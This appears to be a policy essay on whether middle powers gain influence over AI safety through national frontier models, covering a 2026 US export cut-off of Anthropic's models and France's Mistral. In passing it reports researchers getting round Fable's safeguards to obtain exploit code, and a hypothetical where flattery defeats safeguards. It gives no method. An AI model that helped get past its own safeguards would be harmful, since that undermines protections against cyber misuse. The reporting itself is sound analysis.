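# Do middle powers gain influence over AI safety by building national frontier models?

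## Sovereign AI, middle powers and what would count as safety influence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, translate, summarise medical papers and plan a delivery route, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Training and running such a model takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 arithmetic operations of training compute. A fixed threshold is convenient for lawyers, but the leading models keep improving, so a model can exceed it and still trail them.

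Frontier developers are the companies that train these models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, name the familiar products as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, all American. The nearest rivals, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese. They release open-weight models, which means they publish the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone with enough hardware can run the models.

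Almost everyone else uses what these companies make and inherits their choices. Training largely determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model has those abilities, including harmful ones such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. A hospital in Lyon or a bank in Seoul can do little to change that. Much therefore depends on the developer's safety practices, meaning how it tests, safeguards, secures, releases and reports on its models.

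Countries in this position are often called middle powers. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what the term means. Earlier writers on AI reserved it for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, although both are drafting some of the most demanding rules for developers anywhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines a middle power as a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but still has some influence over the technology as a market, a regional power or a regulator. Influence as a supplier or partner also counts, since some of these countries make things that frontier developers cannot do without.

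The paper classifies a country as hosting no frontier developer if, by outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a model at or above California's compute threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are the boundary cases. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated compute falls below the threshold. Britain is also hard to classify, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner. The paper counts Britain among the middle powers.

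### From "AI Nationalism" to 184 projects

In *AI Nationalism*, published in June 2018, the British technology investor Ian Hogarth predicted that rapid progress in machine learning would create a new kind of geopolitics, in which governments would back national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for talent. He listed nine measures a state might take, roughly from the most common, research grants, to the least common, nationalisation, and he expected governments to use the more drastic ones much more often. His main example was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014 for £400 million. Hogarth found it hard to believe that Britain was better off for the sale, and asked whether the government should reverse it.

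Hogarth called nationalism a dangerous path and wanted AI to end up as a global public good, something like GPS. In the interim, national investment would give Britain "a credible seat at the table" while others settled the big questions. He thought that stronger positions for Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea would make the cooperative outcome more likely. His argument contains much of the later case for national models, but also a premise about cost that is now out of date. In 2018 the leading companies' compute bills ran to hundreds of millions of dollars, which a national treasury could easily afford, and Hogarth concluded that a country like Germany or Singapore could in theory compete head to head. A single large cluster of chips now costs three to five billion dollars.

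Governments have since taken up the ambition under the name of sovereign AI, a state's effort to control some of the models, computing power, data or rules on which its use of AI depends. Joshi's *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (2026) calls complete sovereignty unrealistic for most nations. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) extends the point to the US and China, whose supply chains also run through other countries, and sets out four strategies for the rest of the world.

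- **Specialise.** A country makes itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which makes it a chokepoint, a stage so concentrated that whoever holds it can cut others off. The difficulty is guessing which niche will matter in the 2030s and then keeping hold of it. Chatham House treats the sale of DeepMind as a cautionary tale.
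- **Align.** A country commits to one superpower in return for access and investment, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. It then has little room to manoeuvre if its patron's priorities shift.
- **Share.** Several countries pool money, rules and bargaining power. The European Union is the most developed example, although its members still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies.
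- **Hedge.** A country mixes suppliers and builds its own systems only where independence is essential. Japan combines Nvidia chips and American cloud services with Japanese-language models for government use. This takes skilled buyers, and it can arouse the suspicion of every supplier at once.

None of the four requires a national model, meaning a general-purpose model trained in a middle power with its government's backing. Chatham House found that national strategies were motivated by national security, growth, public services, geopolitical advantage and national values, which have little to do with how American companies test their products. Influence over safety was never a goal of most of these programmes, and a programme can be worth the money without it.

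The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) shows most clearly how far governments have acted on the idea. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, first published it in April 2026 and updated it in August. To be listed, a project needs a documented government commitment, a stated national purpose and real resources. Where budgets are public, it needs at least $2 million of government money for infrastructure, or $250,000 for a model or dataset. There was one such project in January 2023. The April edition listed 139, according to Chavez, who co-wrote it, in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. By the middle of 2026 the total had reached 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Most are data centres and other infrastructure, and just under a third involve models.

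According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China, based on June 2025 data on chip clusters. Woodward and Rogoyski note in the April edition that all fifty top-ranked models came from those two countries, though the August wording is "virtually all".

The national projects mostly rely on the same suppliers. In April about 70 per cent of them had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those projects involved an American company. By August the share with a foreign partner had fallen to 63 per cent, but four-fifths of those still involved an American company, so roughly half of all tracked projects disclose an American partner. Nvidia alone supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that when a government builds a data centre to escape American cloud companies, it moves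 its exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

The dip from 70 to 63 per cent may partly reflect growing independence, but the measure misses some foreign dependence. CNAS means to count any firm whose technology a project critically depends on, even without a formal partnership. Yet its entry for A.X K1, a large South Korean model, lists only South Korean partners while recording that the model trained on as many as 1,536 Nvidia chips. Projects without a disclosed foreign partner may still run on foreign hardware, so the true dependence is probably higher than the headline figure. The Index also leaves out laws and governance schemes that come without investment in technology. It measures capacity but doesn't show whether that capacity leads to influence.

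### How a national model could bring influence

From here on, "safety influence" means a change in a frontier developer's safety practices that would not have happened without the country's action. A national model might produce such a change in four ways, each of which depends on conditions that may not hold.

The first is bargaining. Whoever can walk away from a deal tends to get better terms, so a government with a decent model of its own could, in principle, refuse an American developer's model unless the company accepts, say, outside testing. For this to work, the national model must be good enough that the country could manage without the American one. It must also run on hardware that the US government cannot easily withhold through export controls, which require suppliers to get a government licence before providing a technology to foreigners. The developer must want the country's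 business, and the government must use its leverage to seek safety measures rather than lower prices, data centres or guaranteed supply.

The quality condition is demanding but not unreasonable. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model that matches the previous year's frontier. Such a model is good enough for much routine work, but they call it "a floor, not parity" in cyber defence, where attackers may have something newer.

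However, a country can get a fallback without training its own model. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. In a joint British and American test, it fell well short of the leading American models, reaching on average step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, against their 28.5. But about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and CNAS judges every one of them far behind the frontier. Parameter count is a crude measure of quality, and governments have good reasons to distrust a Chinese model. Even so, the best fallback available to many governments is probably an open-weight model they can download.

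Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* considers a bargain in which Washington would assure other countries of access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments. Under that bargain, the middle power would be the one changing its behaviour. Stanford FSI adds that many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and that without trust such assurances matter less than mutual leverage. This is an argument for having some kind of leverage, but it doesn't show that a national model supplies it.

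Expertise is the second route. Engineers who have trained a large model know where things go wrong and can tell a thorough test from a superficial one. Chatham House similarly argues that selective work on frontier AI helps a state understand the capabilities and risks of new systems. But this expertise gives a state influence only if skills learned on a modest model carry over to a much stronger one, the engineers work for the state or at least advise it, and the stronger model's developer lets them examine it. A government might also hire such people directly into a safety institute, a state body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent testing and the skills to go with it cost tens of millions of dollars a year, far less than training a model near the frontier. The case for building a model to gain expertise therefore depends on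 whether training one teaches a government something it could not learn by testing other people's models.

The third route is Hogarth's seat at the table. It requires that having a model helps a country get a seat, and that the negotiations produce rules developers must obey. The first condition looks doubtful. Five of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the Council of Europe's convention on AI were Latin American, Schwab and colleagues note, and none of those five has a frontier developer. Middle powers without a frontier developer have also helped to shape the international AI summits. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, focuses his criticism on the second condition. According to Schwab and colleagues, he holds that no international instrument can bind an American government that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic imperative. In *How AI Safety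 Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, he urges safety advocates to turn from global governance to the national interests of middle powers.

The last route is legal. A middle power ordinarily has to govern models built elsewhere, by companies it can neither license nor tax. With a developer on its own soil, it could inspect the training run and attach conditions to a release. This is the most direct of the four routes, but if the domestic company is not at the frontier, the state has gained power over the wrong company. Its rules would then amount to safety influence only if frontier developers copied them or the domestic company caught up. The state would also have a conflict of interest, since a government that has put public money and national pride into a champion has reasons to go easy on it. Hogarth's own list of state actions includes shaping standards to suit domestic companies.

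In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht calls building one's own models at all costs a waste of time and resources, and recommends modest national capabilities alongside a varied set of import deals. He and Dean Ball have argued that the race worth winning for middle powers is to adapt frontier AI to their own governments and economies. Yet Reed reports that Leicht also thinks allied democracies should jointly build their own frontier models, at around $500 billion over four years. These positions are compatible, because if only a frontier model confers real leverage, a country that alone builds a model well short of the frontier gets some security of supply and not much else.

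### Four grades of result, and five questions

"Influence" covers too much to be useful without some grading. Take an invented country, Norvia, and an invented frontier developer, Halden.

**Access** means being able to use a model. Halden lets Norvia's cyber-security agency use a restricted model to look for flaws in the software that runs Norvia's power grid. This makes Norvia safer but doesn't change how Halden handles the model.

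**Information** is early knowledge of a model's risks. Three weeks before launching a model, Halden tells Norvia's safety institute that the model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. Norvia's hospitals and police can prepare, but the launch goes ahead as planned.

**Change** means that a safety practice is altered. Norvia's institute carries out pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders examine the model before its public release, and finds that a few lines of flattery get past the safeguards. Halden rebuilds the safeguards before launch, which it would not have known to do without the test.

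**Veto** is the power to stop or delay a release. Halden has signed a contract that forbids it to launch until Norvia's institute agrees in writing, and the institute holds the model back for two months. If the contract covered only sales in Norvia, the institute would still have a veto, but a much smaller one.

Countries do not necessarily progress from one grade to the next. One could force a change by public pressure without ever having had early information, and another could have excellent access for years without getting any further. Information and change also overlap slightly. A developer that opens its unreleased models to outside testers because a government asked has already made a modest change to how it tests, though acting on what the testers find would be a larger one.

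Each of the cases that follow faces the same five questions.

1. *What did the country build?* It may be a model, a data centre, a safety institute or a law, and the date matters as much as the object. CNAS warns that announced projects may never materialise, and its investment totals mix statements of intent with money already spent.
2. *How far is it from the frontier?* Training compute gives a rough answer, and results on the same tests as the leading models give a better one.
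3. *Whose chips does it run on?* A fallback that depends on American hardware is weakest in exactly the quarrel for which a government would want it.
4. *What did a frontier developer change?* The answer should name a company, a practice and a date. A pledge at a summit does not count until somebody does something differently.
5. *Did the national model cause the change?* A country may have both a national model and some influence, and owe the influence to its market, its laws or its testers. The most useful evidence is a comparison: if a country without a national model obtained the same thing from the same developer, the model was probably not what did it.

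## The American cut-off of June 2026: who lost access to Claude Mythos and Fable

The case for a national model as a fallback was largely hypothetical until June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. One model came back after nineteen days, but the other was at first available again only to American organisations.

### From fifteen countries to none

In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their code before attackers had a similar model. On 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, across more than fifteen countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude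 Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists fourteen of these countries, citing the Financial Times: France, Germany, Belgium and five others in Europe, plus Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia and New Zealand.

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier and one of the newcomers, lost its place almost at once. The White House asked Anthropic to remove it over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, though nobody had yet threatened export controls. The carrier denies having such ties. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, it had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, and the US concern was about its parent, SK Group.

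On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners, and put Fable 5 on general sale with heavy restrictions on security work. Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, then found a way round some of those restrictions, and Amazon reported this to the administration.

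At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos or Fable. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It also covered cyber defenders in America's partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) told customers that evening.

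The government and Anthropic still disagree about how serious the flaw was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, for the government's version. Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify a few minor vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. The company later reported that every other model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic is not a neutral source, but about 100 security professionals signed an open letter making a compatible point, that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, though not uniquely good at it.

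The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and replies. The paper reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of American organisations, while Anthropic negotiated with the government over access for its remaining partners at home and abroad.

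OpenAI faced a milder form of the same pressure. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release. The government had requested the limit but had not imposed a licence requirement.

### A licence to use a running service

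The US Commerce Department normally publishes lists of which goods, software and technical knowledge need an export licence for which destinations. It can bypass these lists with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public comment. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security notes that the letters usually concern particular customers suspected of weapons-related work, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

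Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, which doesn't obviously explain why the order applied equally to Canadians.

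It is also unclear what Anthropic exports when somebody abroad types a question into Fable. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. The first is the model's weights, which are plainly technology but never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. The second is individual answers, which might count as technology if they contained information necessary for, say, building a controlled hacking tool. The third is access to the running model, which is what Commerce targeted. Yet in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that using software remotely was not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred.

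Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Commerce might defend the change by arguing that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask a model a vast number of questions and train its own model on the answers (distillation). The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, with much work, but the regulations don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export of that code. Legion LegalTech, an American customer whose developers in Canada lost access to Fable, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

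The weakness of the legal case should give little reassurance to a government in Paris or Seoul. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 without any order.

For foreign buyers, losing a hosted model is very different in practice from facing chip controls, because access can end in an evening. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Media UK, observes that chip restrictions are generally announced in advance, so companies can plan around them. Data centres also keep the chips they already have when the rules change.

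### Who the trusted partners were

According to Semafor, the exemption of 26 June covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Anthropic described them as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption extended to the approved organisations' foreign employees, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". A French engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while the people defending France's own grid could not.

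There is no public evidence that countries with a national model, a large investment in compute or a safety institute fared better during the cut-off than countries without one.

France lost both models on the same evening as everybody else, despite having Mistral, the strongest developer in the European Union. Even before the cut-off, Mistral had not obviously helped France, since Belgium and New Zealand appear on the same list of Glasswing countries and have no comparable developer. The order also made no exception for Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that by September Anthropic had declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 for testing before release.

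The United Arab Emirates has tied its AI programme to American suppliers and accepted American conditions on its chips. After the controls ended, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, Omran Sharaf, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that it was "very important that trusted partners and strategic partners are included in the process". His remark suggests that the Emirates had not been included.

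The only hint of favourable treatment comes from South Korea and predates the order of 12 June. SK hynix and Samsung, two of the largest suppliers of memory chips for AI and both investors in Anthropic, received Mythos in the June expansion. SK hynix belongs to the same group as SK Telecom, so the American worry about the parent applied to it too, but only SK Telecom is known to have lost its place. Washington may have taken SK hynix's chip supply into account, or it may equally have worried more about a telephone network than a chip factory. The order made no exception for either chipmaker.

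The allies tried to negotiate. The G7 leaders met at Evian in France that month, and President Macron held a separate meeting there with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Reuters, quoted in *G7 „Trusted Partners“ für KI* (2026), reported talks about a scheme under which approved countries or companies could use the restricted models for cyber defence. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that the leaders did not discuss the directive with the companies and that nothing conclusive came of the meeting. Exemptions for American organisations came about ten days later.

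The allies may have lost less than the cut-off suggests. Mythos 5 had been available for three days, to a few partners, and each of the 150 newer Glasswing members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving any access. The order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so organisations already using the older Mythos Preview should have kept it. Probably few foreign institutions had a working Mythos 5 and lost it. Many more people lost Fable, but its safeguards already blocked much of the security work that a government would most want such a model to do.

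Washington, by contrast, exercised a veto over two models and obtained a change in how Anthropic safeguards one of them. 9to5Mac reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. Anthropic also promised early access to models and safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for joint research. It made all of these promises to the US government, which had legal authority over the company and had received a warning from its largest investor, but owned no frontier model.

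### What a fallback was worth

Most foreign users could still fall back on other American models on the evening of 12 June, because Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online. A bank in Madrid that had moved its programmers to Fable on Tuesday, for example, could move them back on Saturday.

Four days into the cut-off, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that offered a fallback outside American control. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. CAISI (2026) put its general ability level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. That made it weaker at cyber work than Opus 4.8, which anyone could still buy. GLM-5.2 would have been the best fallback only if Washington had cut off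 much more than it did.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, measures the lag as the time between an open model's release and that of the closed model it matches. On 70 short tasks, such as reverse engineering a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

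AISI's estimate offers limited reassurance to anyone relying on a fallback, because it measures only past progress. The models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has recorded. AISI warns that its estimate cannot predict whether open models will repeat the jump. The allies lost access to Mythos 5, which has the abilities that came with that jump.

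Moonshot's Kimi K3 gave the first indication of what a fallback might offer in another cut-off. It appeared on 16 July, two weeks after the controls ended, so it was no use to anyone in June. The British and American institutes tested it together and reported the results in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. The hardest stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The other test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The American average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide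 margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network | not given | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 and 7 in 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 did clearly better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the closed models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the last column shows roughly what a trusted partner can get, which is more than an ordinary Fable customer gets. The simulated network also had no defenders, and the Kimi K3 results are preliminary.

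A weaker model can still be useful. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such models also cost less to run. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

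But open-weight models are a safety problem for the same reason they are a good fallback for governments after June 2026. Once copies are in circulation, nobody can withdraw them or repair their safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the joint test. A middle power that relies on such models is better protected against another American cut-off, but it has no say over how anyone else uses them.

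### Two readings of June

Many European politicians responded by calling for AI sovereignty, including Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who agree on little else. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests that the episode could be Europe's wake-up call. The argument for sovereignty is that a country without its own model depends on the discretion of one American official. Lutnick gave no warning in June, and Commerce can still withdraw access whenever it chooses. The next order might also cover Opus and GPT, in which case even a mediocre national model would keep hospitals and tax offices running.

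On the other reading, a national model below the frontier would not have replaced what the allies lost. It would have given France or South Korea a substitute for Opus 4.8, which they could still use. They had lost the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, and no middle power had a model that could match those abilities. The two open models that AISI picked as most likely to lead on cyber were both Chinese.

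The second reading fits June better. The first is an argument about a wider cut-off, which has not happened, though insuring against one is a serious reason to act. Even then, downloading an open-weight model is cheaper than training one, so the main reason to train one is distrust of Chinese models, which is a much narrower case than the politicians were making.

An analysis from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee would at least address the loss of access, though it would be hard to hold an administration to one when it had just cut off its allies' cyber defenders. The allies also have to ask for a guarantee while they still have something to offer. In late June, while they had no access to Mythos 5, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led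 effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. If any of them asked for access to Mythos 5 in return, they had not received it by the time the controls ended.

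## France: Mistral as a national developer

After June, the best remaining argument for training a national model was that a government might not trust the Chinese models it could download instead. Mistral AI now uses much the same argument to sell its models. Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded the company in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. On 29 October 2026, it published the weights of its newest flagship, Mistral Large 4, which has one trillion parameters. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Pierre Stock, the company's vice-president of science, used the American cut-off as a selling point, since nobody can withdraw a model whose weights are public. Stock also warned that China might restrict exports of its own models.

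Mistral is a private company, but the French state backs it. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, owns shares, and the armed forces ministry has a framework agreement to use its models. In February 2025 President Macron told television viewers to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT.

### How good Large 4 is

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, Mistral's Large 4 scores 26, far above the company's other current models, Medium 3.5 and Small 4, which score 5 and 4. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 higher still. The best Chinese models with published weights scored 32 in late October,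 below the 36 scored by Claude Haiku 5.5, a much weaker model than Opus (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

Mistral makes larger claims for coding and cyber defence, and they only partly hold up. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's code, Mistral reports 19.7 per cent for Large 4, just ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis ran the test with its own software and got 28 per cent from an updated version of that DeepSeek model and 46 per cent from Opus 5.5. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model on cyber, but Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows it at 51 per cent, behind two Chinese open models at 56 and 57. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concludes that the independent tests expose gaps in programming but support the company's security claims.

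In one of the cyber tests, a model has to reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, and that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Large 4's lead over those two models therefore mostly reflects a difference in safeguards and doesn't show that it is better at hacking.

Large 4 probably falls below California's frontier threshold of 10^26 operations, like the earlier Mistral models that Schwab and colleagues assessed. Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that training took roughly two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so all 3,800 would perform about 5 × 10^25 in two months at full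 capacity. Large training runs usually achieve 20 to 40 per cent of the theoretical maximum, though less precise arithmetic can double the speed. That suggests a total between 1 and 4 × 10^25, at most two-fifths of the threshold.

### Dutch money and American chips

In September 2025 the Dutch company ASML put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. ASML got about 11 per cent of the company, and Reuters reported that this made it the largest shareholder. Nvidia, Bpifrance and American venture funds including Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst also took part.

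Mistral has spent heavily on its own data centres. Stock says the company trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster in France, which he called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". According to IntuitionLabs, Mistral borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to buy 13,800 more Nvidia chips for a site near Paris. It also has a €1.2 billion data-centre deal in Sweden. France's biggest project, which Chatham House describes as Europe's largest AI campus, has Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state fund, as partners.

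Mistral controls the training, the weights and the data center buildings, but all its chips come from Nvidia. If the US government blocked chip sales to France, Mistral could keep running Large 4 but would struggle to train Large 5.

### The fight over foundation models

France had its best chance to shape safety rules in 2023, when the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. The European Parliament wanted legal duties for developers of foundation models, the usual term then for general-purpose models. By October negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models. At a meeting on 10 November, officials from France, Germany and Italy rejected any binding rules for foundation models, and the talks ended early, Euractiv reported.

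The three governments then circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Under these codes, developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do, its limits and how the developer tested it. Breaking a code would at first carry no penalty. Legal duties would apply to particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, because the governments thought the risk lay in the application and not in the underlying technology.

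Mistral had lobbied for much the same thing. Its lobbyist, Cédric O, had been France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, and became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder. In June 2023 he helped to organise an open letter in which more than 150 European executives attacked the Parliament's draft. He later warned that the Act could kill Mistral. He and Mensch, who both had a large financial interest in the rules, also sat on the committee that the French government set up in September 2023 to advise it on generative AI.

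The three governments lost on the main point. The deal of December 2023 imposed binding duties on documentation and copyright on every developer of a general-purpose model. It imposed stricter duties, including testing and incident reporting, on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. But France also got an exemption from part of the documentation for open-source developers whose models did not pose systemic risk, and codes of practice remained as a way of showing compliance with the law. The threshold was also high enough that none of Mistral's models came near it at the time.

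### Did owning Mistral change France's position?

The timing suggests that it did. In May 2022, a year before Mistral existed, France held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of member governments and proposed legal requirements for general-purpose AI. Eighteen months later, it was trying to keep such requirements out of the AI Act. The country holding the presidency is supposed to broker a compromise, so the 2022 text may not reflect what France wanted. But Macron more or less gave the reason for France's later position days after the December deal, when he complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and that Britain, France's closest rival in AI, would have no such rules for foundation models.

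Italy doesn't fit this explanation well, because it signed the same paper without having a developer like Mistral. Germany had Aleph Alpha, a smaller company that also opposed the rules. The argument for regulating uses instead of models was also older than Mistral. *Time* later reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU in 2022 against treating its general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves. Some French officials would probably have resisted the Parliament's draft even without Mistral.

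In defence of this position, Mensch said at the time that Mistral supported strict product-safety law, and that the company building a bank's chatbot knows far more about how people will use it than the company that trained the model. Mistral had around two dozen employees in late 2023, so compliance work that Google would hardly notice could have taken up much of its own engineers' time. That would probably have left the European market entirely to American companies. Officials also doubted that anyone yet knew how to write good tests for such models.

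The last point was fair in 2023, but the rest of the defence doesn't address dangers that come from the model itself. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, a rule about banks' chatbots won't prevent that. Supporters also presented Mistral as Europe's independent, open alternative to the large American companies. In February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and released its new flagship model with closed weights. Several members of the European Parliament felt misled.

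On balance, Mistral gave France a stronger reason to oppose duties on developers, though probably not its only one, and a credible company to present to the other governments. France worked to weaken duties that would also bind American developers, whereas the argument for building a national model is that it would help a country strengthen such duties.

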